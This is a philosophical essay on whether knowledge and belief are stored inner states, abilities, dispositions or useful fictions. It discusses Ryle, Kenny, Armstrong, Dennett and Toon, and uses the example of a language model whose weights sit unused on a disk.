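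A functionalist can say that the two learners share a more general state, the one people are in when they can produce the next number by some reliable method. But this description only restates that each learner can go on, and does not explain why she can. A more detailed description would explain something, but the more detail it contains, the fewer of the people who understand the series it will fit. Research may find a useful level of description in between, but the functionalist's definition does not guarantee that there is one.

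The reply also does not refute Wittgenstein's remark that the application is still a criterion of understanding. If a scanner indicated that a healthy, willing pupil was in the supposed state of understanding, but he wrote nonsense for weeks, we would conclude that we had been wrong about what the scanner detects. Researchers can learn which inner states go with understanding only by starting with people who already show that they understand.

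### A language model in a cupboard

Suppose a company has trained a language model that can hold a conversation in French. The weights are saved on a disk, and no computer is running the model. Does the model know French?

Questions about timing and interruption have much the same answers for the model as for the sleeping woman. We could say that the model has known French since its training ended in March, and it would again be odd to add "uninterruptedly". Turning off the computer did not make it forget anything. But the woman will wake up by herself, while the disk will do nothing until somebody connects it to a computer with the right software. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has stressed how passive a model is when considered by itself.

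The disk differs from a French dictionary, which nobody thinks knows French, in what has to be added to get a conversation out of it. A reader using the dictionary has to supply the grammar and the sense of what to say. The software that runs a model multiplies and adds numbers, and it would work just as well with the weights of a model trained only on Finnish. Whatever is special to French in the answers therefore comes from the weights and from what the user types.

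The model differs most from a person in how we can check it. An engineer can load it and ask it something in French, as we would with the woman, but can also compare its file with a backup, digit by digit, and establish that no weight has changed since March.

This comparison falls short of the independent test that Wittgenstein wanted. It proves that this is the same file that produced good French in March. We could learn nothing from it about a file of unknown origin, which would be like one of Wittgenstein's imaginary seeds. To meet his demand in full, a researcher would have to work out from the structure of an unfamiliar set of weights that the model could speak French, without first seeing any of its French.

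Even a complete record of the apparatus isn't enough to establish when the knowledge began. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a trainer teaching people to read aloud mechanically. A pupil who has been making random sounds gets a word right by accident, then gradually gets more right, until the trainer says that he can read. Wittgenstein holds that it makes no sense to ask which word he read first unless we lay down a rule, such as counting from the first fifty in a row that he gets right. An objector says that we would know if we could see the connections forming in the pupil's brain. We can see the connections in a language model, because engineers can save every weight at every step of training. They still could not identify the step at which the model began to know French without first choosing a test and a pass mark. The choice would matter less if the model's scores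 rose sharply within a few steps, but the engineers would still need to test its French to find that rise.

Some things about the disk are literally states. Each weight has a definite value, which has not changed since March. When the model runs, its activations at any moment are literally a state of the computation too, but it has no activations while the disk is in the cupboard. It is also literally true that a suitable computer running these weights will produce answers in French.

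Whether any of this is a state of knowing French remains in dispute. If the model can also handle German and knows how to poach an egg, the weights as a whole are no more a state of knowing French than of knowing those other things. To identify a state of knowing French in particular, researchers would have to find a narrower feature of the weights that accounts for the model's French and not its other abilities, and there may not be one.

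Wittgenstein describes a doctor who is asked about a patient with a mended leg and a doubtful spine. The doctor says that the patient can walk "as far as the state of his leg is concerned". The same qualification is useful for a language model stored in a cupboard, which can speak French as far as its weights are concerned. That would still be true if every computer able to run the model were scrapped, even though the model could then not speak at all.

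## Abilities, dispositions and the structures that underlie them

The storehouse picture and the state picture both place a person's knowledge inside her. The main alternative is that knowing something means being able to do certain things. On this view, a sleeping woman knows French because she can follow a conversation or read a newspaper in it, although she is doing neither. Socrates hinted at this when he said that the owner of the aviary has power over birds he isn't holding, and so did Reid when he called memory a kind of habit.

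The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" only for powers to act, so speaking French counts as an ability but understanding French does not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. People who equate knowledge with ability usually use the word more broadly, to cover both. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* points out a more serious problem: philosophers use abilities to explain concepts, knowledge and the mind, but mostly leave abilities unexplained. If knowing French is an ability, for example, we still need to explain what makes it true that someone has it while she is asleep.

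### Ryle's inference-tickets

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that talking about unexercised abilities and dispositions tempts people to invent hidden facts. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, a chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he considers a sleeping man who can read French and a dry lump of sugar that is soluble in water. We seem to give each an attribute while putting it "into cold storage", yet a thing either has an attribute or lacks it. One way to resolve this is to suppose that we are reporting something already happening out of sight in the man and the sugar. Ryle thinks that older theories of mental faculties made this mistake and ended up with causes that exist in "a sort of limbo world".

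Ryle's own solution is that many true statements do not report facts. He starts with laws of nature. Someone who knows how a pendulum's length affects its swing can measure two pendulums and work out how much slower the longer one will be, without timing either. The law doesn't mention these two pendulums. Ryle calls it an "inference-ticket", which entitles whoever has it to move from one statement of fact to another. We would not say that a student had learned the law if he could only recite it.

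A statement about a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, is a similar inference ticket for a single thing or person. To call this lump of sugar soluble is to say that it would dissolve in any water at any time. To say that the sleeper knows French is to say that he will respond sensibly if someone speaks to him in French or shows him a French newspaper. Anyone who knows this and hears that he has read a telegram in French can conclude that he understood it. Ryle accepts that the ticket is vague. We still say the man knows French if he fails to respond when he is drunk or in a panic, or if he mistranslates a highly technical treatise.

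Ryle compares people who insist on a hidden process to people who think that an inference, like a train, needs rails to run on. He points out that we often know that a wire conducts electricity, or that someone knows French, without having found any such process. People who believe in the process infer it from the success of our ordinary predictions. But if those predictions need a hidden process to justify them, then so does this inference, and so on without end.

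This is a good argument against anyone who thinks we aren't entitled to call sugar soluble until we have found the hidden fact, but not against someone who accepts that we are and wants to know why sugar dissolves. Ryle claims that finding the hidden process would only entitle us to make predictions we already make, which is wrong in the case of sugar. Sugar dissolves because parts of its molecules form weak bonds with water molecules. A chemist who knows this can also predict that sugar will hardly dissolve in cooking oil, which nobody could learn just from knowing that it dissolves in water.

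Ryle's contrast between dispositions and events was nevertheless very influential. Alston (1971) remarks in *Dispositions and Occurrences* that even some of Ryle's ablest critics accepted the way he framed the issue.

### Whisky and its alcohol

Anthony Kenny agrees that the mind is a matter of abilities, but he says more about what is inside. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain* (2013), he uses the example of a car that can slow down. The car is the possessor of the ability, and it exercises the ability when the driver touches the pedal and the car slows. Kenny calls the brake mechanism the vehicle of the ability, meaning the part or feature that lets the possessor exercise it.

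In earlier work, Kenny used whisky as an example. Whisky has the power to intoxicate, and it exercises that power when somebody gets drunk on it. The vehicle of the power is the alcohol, which a chemist can distil off and weigh. Nobody can weigh the power itself. Kenny says an ability has "neither length nor breadth nor location".

Kenny thinks that philosophers have repeatedly tried to get rid of abilities by reducing them either to their exercise or to their vehicle, the structure that underlies them. Hume reduced them to their exercise when he called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. If he were right, whisky would have the power to intoxicate only while someone was getting drunk, and whisky in a sealed bottle would lack it. Kenny regards behaviourism, which tries to identify the mind with behaviour, as the same mistake. He observes that one can know the hymn *Adeste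 Fideles* for years without ever singing it.

Reducing an ability to its vehicle is more tempting. Kenny finds this reduction in Descartes, who identified the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and in modern materialists who identify the mind with the brain. He calls the latter a category mistake, because a brain is a material object and a mind is a capacity. One vehicle can also underlie several powers. The alcohol in the whisky also allows it to burn and keeps it liquid in a kitchen freezer. If each of these powers were identical to the alcohol, they would all be the same power, which they plainly aren't. Different vehicles can also underlie the same ability, as disc brakes and drum brakes do in cars.

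The political theorist Peter Morriss calls reducing people's power to their resources the "vehicle fallacy". A party with 45 of the 100 seats in a parliament can pass very little if a single rival has the other 55, but a great deal if ten quarrelling parties share them. Dowding replies that the reduction is not a fallacy if we measure the resources correctly. In this example it would help to count every party's seats, but then we are no longer looking only at what the one party has. Similarly, to learn what a brain or a file of weights enables something to do, we may have to look at more than the brain or the file.

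The vehicle of an ability, meaning whatever underlies it, can be very unlike a store. Alcohol is the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate and of its power to burn. It resembles something stored in that it stays in the bottle while nobody is drinking and has a rough location. But no portion of the alcohol belongs to one power rather than the other. The whisky can exercise either power without anyone retrieving it first, and nobody could remove one power by taking out alcohol and leave the other unchanged. So learning that an ability has a vehicle does not tell us that an item was stored.

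Kenny leaves open whether every mental ability has a vehicle. Wittgenstein doubted whether remembering needs a cause in the nervous system. Kenny admits that this doubt conflicts with his own understanding of causality, but he does not claim to have refuted it.

### Whether a brain can store what a person knows

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker apply this way of thinking to memory research in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They accuse many neuroscientists of talking nonsense rather than of saying something false. As Schaal explains in a review, they think the central error is the "mereological fallacy" of ascribing to the brain what makes sense only when ascribed to the whole animal, such as remembering a telephone number. The complaint is old. Kenny quotes Aristotle's remark that saying the soul gets angry is like saying that it weaves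 or builds a house.

Their argument about storage goes roughly as follows:

1. To remember something is to retain knowledge that one acquired earlier.
2. Knowledge is an ability, or something very like one. The woman who knows her parents' number can give it, dial it and correct a misprint.
3. A person can retain an ability, but it makes no sense to store one. A swimmer who keeps her ability to swim through the winter has not put it anywhere.
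4. So what she retains when she remembers the number is not something her brain could store.

Bennett and Hacker also distinguish possessing knowledge from containing it. A woman who knows a number possesses that knowledge. Her address book contains it because somebody wrote the digits there, but the book doesn't know anything. Bennett and Hacker hold that a brain neither possesses nor contains knowledge. It cannot know the number because it is not a person, and it does not contain the number because nothing is written in it. Even if something were written there, the woman could not read it as she reads her address book.

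The mereological fallacy is a real error, but we can talk about storage without committing it. "Remembers" applies to people and animals, whereas "stores" also applies to barns, disks and organs. The liver, for example, literally stores sugar as glycogen. So the idea of an organ storing something is not absurd, and the question is what a brain could store.

If knowledge is an ability, Bennett and Hacker are right that a brain can't store it. But the brain might still store the number, as the address book does without storing anyone's ability to do anything. Kenny is also right that the alteration in a magnetic tape is not a memory and that playing the tape is not remembering, but the tape has still recorded the music. To rule out a record in the brain, Bennett and Hacker need the further claim that nothing in the brain carries information as the writing in the address book does. No one wrote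 in the woman's brain, but a tree's rings show its age without anyone having written them. Bennett and Hacker can reply that the rings are only evidence from which a person has to infer the tree's age. That distinction is fair, but researchers can use "record" in this weaker sense without talking nonsense.

In a foreword to Bennett and Hacker's book, the physiologist Denis Noble suggests testing new ways of talking in science by stating the opposite of a claim and asking whether any conceivable experiment could decide between the two. The claim that learning leaves a lasting change in the brain passes easily, because the experiments in which drugs impaired the memories of mice bear on it. The claim that this change carries content is still unsettled, but it passes too, because reading a memory from a resting brain would be strong evidence for it.

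On this argument, talk of storage in the brain may still be true, but at best it describes the vehicle of what a person knows, not her knowing it. The difference matters because people often move from the first to the second without noticing. They find a change in some cells, call it a memory, and then wonder what in the brain reads it.

In *Memory in Neuroscience*, Wolpaw rejects the idea of memory as information storage on scientific grounds, arguing that it is inadequate for understanding the nervous system. He instead defines memories as sequences of events that connect a remote experience with present behaviour. His definition still requires something that lasts, because the sequences must include persistent events to bridge the time between the two.

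### What the untested rubber band has in common with the tested one

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong thought that Ryle had left out the most important thing about dispositions. In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), he considers a rubber band that stretches an inch whenever someone pulls it with a certain force. Suppose someone pulls it that way on Monday and Wednesday but leaves it in a drawer on Tuesday. Armstrong asks what justifies our belief that it would have stretched an inch on Tuesday if someone had pulled it that way.

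His own answer is that something about the structure of the band makes it stretch, and that this structure was presumably still there on Tuesday. Ryle can say only that it is the same band, but a thing can change without becoming a different thing. Ryle himself accepts the statement "the rubber began to lose its elasticity last summer." It is hard to see why this loss would have begun last summer if elasticity is only an inference ticket, and much easier if the rubber was perishing.

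Armstrong concludes that when we ascribe a disposition to something, we are saying that it is in a state, which we identify by its effects. If we call a glass brittle, we mean that it has some property that makes it break when struck, and scientists can find out which property that is. Paterson (2021) describes a related view, on which the distinction between dispositional and structural applies to our words and not to the properties they stand for. We have to mention breaking to explain what "fragile" means, but we can explain "spherical" without mentioning rolling, even though a spherical thing may well roll. On this view, a single property could have both a dispositional description and a structural one.

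In a few cases of learning, researchers have a good idea of the underlying structure. Touching the siphon of *Aplysia*, a large sea slug, makes it pull in its gill, and it pulls harder after an electric shock to the tail. This change is called sensitisation, and *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* counts it among the simple forms of learning whose neural basis neuroscientists have discovered. Roughly, the slug's sensory nerve cells come to release more of a chemical messenger onto the cells that move the gill. This is a literal, lasting state of the animal that explains the stronger reflex, but it does not describe the shock, and the slug does not look anything up when it responds.

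The rubber band is a strong reason to think that a disposition usually has an underlying structure, but a weaker reason to think that we describe that structure whenever we ascribe the disposition. A woman may be a widow because her husband died of pneumonia, but someone who calls her a widow says nothing about pneumonia. Armstrong can accept this, because on his view we say only that there is *some* suitable structure, just as "widow" implies that the husband died of something. Even that may be too strong, since Wittgenstein's imaginary seeds have no such structure, and a gardener could still truly say that one of them would grow into a poppy. Physicists also know of no structure inside an electron that makes it repel other electrons.

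In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) treat dispositions as relatively uncontroversial, since things have them just by being disposed to behave in certain ways. They use "powers" for hypothetical properties that philosophers posit to explain such behaviour. Armstrong preferred to explain the behaviour by structures. Anyone who offers either explanation is claiming more than that the thing has the disposition.

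### When the trigger changes the thing

Ryle's account suggests a very simple definition, which philosophers call the conditional analysis:

*x* is disposed to do M when C happens if and only if, if C happened, *x* would do M.

Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, lists the analysis of dispositional statements as hypothetical ones among Ryle's achievements. On this analysis, to call a thing soluble is to say that it would dissolve if it were put in water. The word "would" is essential, because if being soluble meant only that a thing had never been in water without dissolving, a stone that had never been in water would be soluble.

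C. B. Martin, who with Max Deutscher had devised the example of the painter, found a serious problem with this definition. The definition implies that a wire is live just when current would flow from it into a conductor that touched it. In *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994), Martin imagines a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor touches the wire and instantly changes whether the wire is live. If the device is set to cut the power, the untouched wire is live even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it, so the disposition is present but the conditional is false. If the device is instead set to turn the power on, the reverse happens, because the untouched wire is dead but current would flow if a conductor touched it.

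The dead wire has a close everyday parallel. A man who has never learned a friend's telephone number, but has it in his phone, will give the right digits if someone asks and waits a moment. That doesn't mean he knew the number before he looked it up.

In other counterexamples, the disposition survives but something prevents it from showing. A fragile glass with enough packing around it will not break if someone knocks it. The packing hasn't made the glass any less fragile. Philosophers call this a mask, and it is a familiar problem for language learners, since someone who speaks good French may freeze when an examiner addresses her in it. (A language model that fails a test may have its ability masked too.)

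Ryle partly anticipated masks when he said that a person who knows French will "ordinarily" cope with most tasks. Simon Kittle gives a more exact account, in which a disposition or ability is defined by a trigger, a response and a set of circumstances, and each different combination gives a different ability. The nervous candidate can therefore, without contradiction, be able to speak French among friends but not in front of an examiner. But on this view knowing French becomes a large and untidy collection of abilities, and we still have to decide how many of them a person needs in order to know French.

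In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis proposed a different remedy for the electro-fink, which is to ask what would happen if the trigger occurred *and* the thing kept its current relevant inner property for long enough. The live wire passes this test, because current would have flowed if the touch had not changed the wire's condition. But this definition mentions an inner property, which Armstrong wanted and Ryle hoped to do without. It also doesn't handle masks, since the glass in its packing keeps its structure and still doesn't break.

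Ryle could answer that he never offered a strict definition, and that a licence to infer can have exceptions, as a train ticket may be no use during a strike. That works as long as the exceptions are rare. But suppose a hypnotist has arranged for a woman's French to vanish for an hour whenever she has occasion to use it. She went to bed fluent, and nothing has yet triggered the suggestion. It seems right to say that she still knows French, although we can't reliably infer from this what she will do. Her past partly distinguishes her from someone who never learned French, but people can forget a language they once learned, so the difference must also depend on her present state. Her case is a strong reason to think that Armstrong was right to look for something inside.

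### What "she knows French" is literally about

Ryle, Kenny and Armstrong all treat "she knows French" as literally true or false. For Ryle, it doesn't report anything that is in her now. If someone adds that she is in a state of knowing French, Ryle could allow the phrase only as another way of licensing the same inferences about what she will do. Kenny takes the sentence to ascribe an ability that she actually has, even in her sleep. The sentence is about her, not her brain, and the ability has no location inside her. A neurologist can also make literal statements about the ability's vehicle, the physical structure that underlies it, but these need their own evidence. For Armstrong, "she knows French" is itself about something inside her, so "a state of knowing French" is literally correct, even if nobody can yet say what the state is like.

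The practical difference appears when a scan and a person's behaviour conflict, as they did for the pupil who wrote nonsense. Suppose this woman lacked the structure that accounted for everyone else's French, but chatted with the neurologists in French for an hour. They would have to conclude that her French had some other vehicle, or perhaps none. Armstrong can reply that some other structure must underlie her French, and he would very probably be right. But the neurologists would know that she spoke French before they found that structure, so Kenny's reading is closer to what people mean when they say that she does.

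## Four accounts of what a belief ascription says

Knowing French is plausibly an ability, but believing that something is true doesn't look like one. A belief has content that can be true or false, as a sentence can. This similarity can suggest that each belief is a sentence stored inside the believer. Philosophers often test that idea with an example they usually credit to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

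You believe that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. You have probably never considered this before, but it would be odd to say that you only just came to believe it, as you might come to believe that stripes deter flies when someone tells you. If a friend had said yesterday that you believed zebras don't wear overcoats, she would have been right, but philosophers disagree about what would have made her right.

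### Sentences in the belief box

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role. In the best-known version, Jerry Fodor argued that people think in a "language of thought", whose symbols are brain states that combine by rules, as words do. You believe that it is raining if you have an inner sentence that means it is raining and it plays the causal role of a belief, which philosophers describe as being in your "belief box".

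A sentence is in the belief box if it functions as a belief, wherever it is located. For example, it combines with your other beliefs when you reason, and with your wish to stay dry when you pick up an umbrella. The same sentence could instead function as a hope or a fear. *Minds, materials and metaphors* (Toon 2020) gives the example of one person who hopes that Derby County will win promotion and another who fears it. On the representationalist view, both have a representation with the same content, but it leads one to cheer for Derby and the other to cheer for their opponents.

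One of Fodor's reasons for believing in inner sentences is that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can believe that the dog chased the cat can also believe that the cat chased the dog. We would expect this if people build both thoughts from the same parts.

The zebra example poses a difficulty for this view, because you presumably had no inner sentence about zebras and overcoats yesterday. You also believed that zebras don't wear wetsuits, that giraffes don't wear overcoats, and that 1,000,001 is greater than 1,000,000. The list of such beliefs is endless, but a brain can store only a limited number of sentences. Representationalists therefore usually distinguish explicit beliefs, which have their own inner sentences, from implicit ones, which the believer could quickly derive from the explicit ones. Perhaps you had stored the information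 that people make overcoats and that wild animals don't put on clothes. If so, your friend's remark was true because of sentences that were not about zebras in overcoats.

It is hard to say how quick the derivation has to be. Yesterday you could also have worked out within seconds that "rhinoceros" contains more than three vowels, but few people would say you believed it then. The philosopher Robert Audi would say you had only a disposition to believe it. A strict representationalist can say the same about the zebras and accept that your friend was, strictly speaking, wrong.

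Fodor cared mostly about beliefs that cause something, and he held that these must be explicit. Dennett's counterexample was a chess program that someone described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was accurate and helped to predict the program's moves, but nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early". Fodor replied that the rules by which a system moves from one thought to the next need not be written inside it, as long as the thoughts themselves are. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a belief ascription can be accurate and useful without matching any item inside the system.

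### Experiments on stored beliefs

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argue in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that psychologists have found regularities in how people acquire, store and change their beliefs, and that structured inner representations explain these regularities best.

To explain how beliefs are acquired, they rely on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. In a 1990 experiment, Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about unfamiliar words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded just afterwards, and people had to press a button. These interruptions made people more likely to later remember false statements as true, but not true ones as false. Gilbert concluded that people accept a statement as they understand it and need further effort to reject it. In terms of the belief box, the sentence enters the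 box as soon as it is understood, and removing it takes effort. But Uri Hasson and colleagues reported in 2005 that the effect disappeared when it was informative to learn that a statement was false, so people may not accept everything they understand.

On the storage account, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that people keep beliefs in separate groups that may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis gave a well-known example from Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions, so he didn't notice that the three beliefs could not all be true.

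Their evidence about change comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions clash. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid people either one dollar or twenty to tell someone that a very dull task was enjoyable. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty did, presumably because they had less excuse for the lie. It is hard to describe what bothered them without mentioning the content of their beliefs.

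These findings are good evidence that the contents of people's beliefs affect what happens in their minds, and Lewis's mistake suggests that people do not hold all their beliefs in one consistent body. The findings are weaker evidence for separate sentences, because a system could be sensitive to a content without having a single item that represents it. The experiments also concerned things that people had just read or done, where a stored record is most plausible, and none tested a belief like the one about the zebras.

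### A profile of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as if it were so. Eric Schwitzgebel's version is broader than Ryle's because it gives feelings and private thoughts as much weight as outward behaviour. He thinks people associate each belief with a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions typical of someone who holds it. On his view, you believe that zebras don't wear overcoats to the extent that you fit the stereotype for that belief.

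Yesterday you fitted the stereotype for the zebra belief very well. You would have said "of course not" if anyone had asked. You would have assumed a photograph of a zebra in an overcoat was a joke, and you would have been astonished to see a real zebra wearing one at a waterhole. On this account your friend's remark was simply true, and nobody has to decide whether you had stored the belief or would have derived it. You fitted the stereotype for the belief about vowels less well, since you would have had to stop and count, and you would not have been astonished to learn that you had miscounted.

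Schwitzgebel's account also allows for people who only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. In one of his examples, Juliet is a philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. But she is surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark, and she takes longer to notice that a Black student is bright. In another, Ben learns that a bridge on his route to work has closed, and would say so if asked, but sets off for the bridge the next morning. Schwitzgebel thinks we can describe everything Juliet and Ben are disposed to do, and that there may be no further fact about whether they really have these beliefs.

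A representationalist would look for that further fact. Perhaps Ben has the right sentence in his belief box and failed to use it while driving. That would explain why he slaps his forehead at the barrier instead of reacting as if he had learned something new. But Schwitzgebel can count the disposition to slap one's forehead as another part of the stereotype.

Critics object that dispositions don't explain behaviour. If you laughed at the photograph because you believed that zebras don't wear overcoats, and believing this consists partly in being disposed to laugh at such photographs, the explanation seems circular. Molière mocked the same kind of explanation in doctors who said that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

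The explanation is thin but informative, because your belief involves many dispositions besides the one to laugh. Someone who hears that you laughed because you believed this, and not because the photograph reminded you of your uncle, can also predict how you would answer a question about zebras. The explanation omits the mechanism. A dispositionalist can leave that to psychologists, and can even accept that the mechanism contains inner sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think "belief" should refer to the mechanism, at least in a science of the mind. So part of the dispute is about what the word is for, and no experiment will settle that.

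### Patterns that an interpreter can find

Interpretationists hold that you have a belief if ascribing it to you is part of the best way to predict and make sense of what you do. On Dennett's account, an interpreter treats you as a rational agent, works out what you ought to believe and want in your situation, and predicts that you will act accordingly. Your friend was right yesterday because any good interpretation of you would have included the belief about zebras. Ascribing the opposite belief would have led to wrong predictions, such as about what you would pack for a safari.

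Dennett denied that this makes belief a mere convenience for the interpreter. But Toon reports in *Fictionalism and the folk* that Dennett also said statements about beliefs are true only if we take them with "a grain of salt". Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity is in the hole in the middle, where nobody expects to find an object. It is still true that the centre of gravity is there, and an engineer who assumes it is elsewhere will make mistakes.

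In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a complete list of the data. Suppose a string of 1,000 binary digits alternates between 0 and 1, with twelve exceptions. Ten binary digits are enough to identify any position in the string, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. So instead of copying out all 1,000 digits, one can state the rule briefly and list the exceptions in another 120. The pattern is real despite the exceptions, and it existed before anyone noticed it.

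People's behaviour also has patterns that a list of physical events would not show. Dennett imagines Martians who know everything about the physical world but never think of people as having beliefs. They could predict the sounds you would make if someone asked about zebras and the marks you would leave on a quiz sheet, but they would not see what the two had in common.

So the pattern is real, although people look for it because it is convenient. But there may be more than one. Two people could describe the string of digits by different rules, with different lists of exceptions, and both descriptions could be shorter than the string. Dennett accepted that two interpretations of a person might likewise be equally good yet disagree about a particular belief, and that nothing further would then settle which was right. This doesn't cast doubt on the belief about zebras, but it could matter a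 great deal for Juliet.

A more serious difficulty is Blockhead, the imaginary machine that only looks up its answers. Its behaviour fits the pattern as well as yours does, so on Dennett's account it should have beliefs, but most philosophers think it has none. Dennett could add requirements about how a system produces its behaviour, but that would move his account closer to representationalism.

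Krzysztof Posłajko describes this middle position differently. He holds that beliefs exist but are not real, and he defends this view against his commentators in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*. He thinks that ordinary people assume something stronger, so their understanding of belief needs revising. *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, one of the commentaries, questions whether they do. Your friend probably had no view on this when she made her remark.

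### The inner notebook

Adam Toon, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, defends mental fictionalism, the view that talk of inner beliefs is a useful pretence. He starts from Kendall Walton's theory of metaphor. If someone asks where Crotone is, you can say that it is on the arch of the Italian boot. You only pretend to claim that there is a giant boot in the Mediterranean, but in doing so you say something true about where the town is. The pretence has rules, so it would be wrong to put Crotone on the shoelaces.

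Toon thinks that people talk about standing beliefs as if everyone carried a notebook inside them. Toon's example, in *Fictionalism and intentionality*, is Tom, who believes that the train to Exeter departs at 12.03. Someone who says Tom believes this pretends that he has an inner note of the time, and thereby asserts something about how he behaves, such as that he hurries to the platform at 12.02 and says "12.03" when someone asks when the train leaves. If he strolled off to the waiting room or said "12.13", the assertion would be false.

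Toon reverses a well-known argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Otto looks up a museum's address in the notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto as Inga's memory does for her, so it is part of what he believes. Toon thinks Inga's memory isn't a notebook, and that people like Otto show where the metaphor came from. In his account, people first used public writing, and then began to describe one another as if they had writing inside them.

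This account handles the zebra case well. You behaved yesterday as if you had a note saying that zebras don't wear overcoats, and since the notebook is only a pretence, nobody has to explain when you wrote it. But the metaphor fits Tom better than it fits you, because people write down train times and they don't write down that zebras don't wear overcoats.

Toon's view resembles behaviourism in holding that facts about behaviour make an ascription true, but he doesn't think a list of those facts could replace the ascription. If John wants to go to Madrid, he may rush to catch a plane, take a ferry to Santander because he is afraid of flying, or gaze at brochures because he thinks he can't afford the trip. The list has no end, and each item depends on something else that John believes or feels. Toon compares this with calling clouds angry, which we can do correctly without being able to say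 what all angry clouds have in common.

Toon's view also differs from that of eliminativists such as Paul Churchland, who think that talk about beliefs belongs to a false theory, which neuroscience may one day replace. Toon thinks that a speaker who ascribes a belief is no more mistaken than one who mentions the Italian boot.

Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, develops another kind of fictionalism, in which "some actions are caused by beliefs" is short for "according to our psychological folklore, some actions are caused by beliefs". Toon objects that this kind of view turns claims about a person's beliefs into claims about folklore. It implies that if the folklore had been different, you would not have believed anything about zebras, although you would have behaved exactly as you do. Parent can reply that he is recommending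 a way to use such sentences rather than describing what people already mean by them.

### Whether anyone is pretending

People who ascribe beliefs don't feel that they are pretending. Toon answers that we often fail to notice familiar metaphors, but can detect them by asking silly questions. In the interview *Inner World as a Useful Fiction* (Mölder 2023), he says that asking which side of his skull a belief is on is like asking which shoulder someone has a chip on.

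The question is silly, but that doesn't show that the ascription is a metaphor. It is just as silly to ask which side of a swimmer her ability to swim is on, and she literally has that ability. Dispositionalists would also expect the question to be silly. Toon also uses Dennett's argument about an imaginary headline, "Scientists Prove Most Left-handers Incapable of Belief". No discovery about left-handers' brains would make us say this, because we already know that they behave as believers do. This is a good argument that ascribing a belief doesn't commit us to an inner item. But if it doesn't, we have less reason to think that the ascription is literally about an inner item, and so less reason to think that anyone is pretending.

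Toon has changed his view of that literal meaning, or at least his emphasis. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, he takes "John believes that planes can fly" to mean, literally, that John has a certain kind of inner state, and says that a fictionalist need not decide whether people have such states. This lets him deny that Blockhead is a true believer, because it lacks the right machinery. In his later chapter, he argues that the everyday idea of an inner representation is incoherent, because representations such as writing and maps depend on social conventions, which can't apply to anything inside a head. But if so, no machinery could have made Blockhead a true believer, and Toon loses his earlier way of distinguishing it from us.

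The argument for incoherence is not very strong either. "Representation" could come to apply literally to brain states, as "current" did to electricity, if scientists explained what gives those states their content. Toon accepts that they might succeed one day, though he doubts that what they found would count as beliefs.

Critics have also asked whether a fiction can explain anything. Kocsis and Pete (2022) argue in *The Sellarsian Fate of Mental Fictionalism* that fictionalists face a dilemma. If they insist that beliefs explain behaviour, they end up close to realism or eliminativism, and if they don't, they give up what belief talk is for. Toon answers that angry clouds can cause someone to fetch an umbrella, because the clouds are in some state that makes it appropriate to call them angry, and that state causes her to fetch it. In the same way, something about you made you laugh at the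 photograph. This is a real causal explanation, but we learn as little about the mechanism from it as from the dispositionalist's.

Another objection is that fictionalism undermines itself, because pretending seems to require mental states such as imagining. Toon replies that pretending is a public activity with rules. An actor at the end of a long tour may be thinking about picking up his children from school, but he is still pretending to be a police inspector. The example shows that someone can pretend without imagining anything at that moment, but not that people who had never imagined anything could have started to put on plays.

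### The 2025 exchange

Toon set out his view at length in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), and *Philosophical Psychology* published several discussions of it in 2025. In *Defending mental fictionalism* (2025), his summary for the journal, Toon places himself between people who take the inner world too literally and behaviourists who don't take it seriously enough.

In *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, Gough (2025) attacks Toon's claim that the inner world is a story we cannot avoid telling. Homer's characters have desires, feelings and plans, but Homer spreads these across several parts of the person, including the chest and the feet, which can be eager to fight. Aristotle grouped thought with digestion and growth. Gough dates the idea of a single inner space for everything mental to the seventeenth century and argues that it harms psychology and our understanding of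 mental illness. If he is right, people ascribed beliefs for thousands of years without the idea of a single inner space.

Gough concedes that this doesn't directly affect what Toon says about particular states such as beliefs. The metaphor of an inner notebook might be much older than the metaphor of an inner room that contains it, and Plato's block of wax is already close to a notebook. But Gough's history makes it unlikely that any one metaphor is essential. People without writing surely ascribed beliefs to one another, and they could hardly have pictured an inner notebook.

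Foster (2025), in *From monkeys to infants*, argues from experiments on animals and babies that can neither talk nor take part in make-believe. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee could see two pieces of food, while a dominant rival could see only one. The low-ranking chimpanzees tended to go for the piece the rival couldn't see. Foster concludes that apes keep track of what others know, and asks how an ability they share could depend on pretence, which seems to demand more of the mind.

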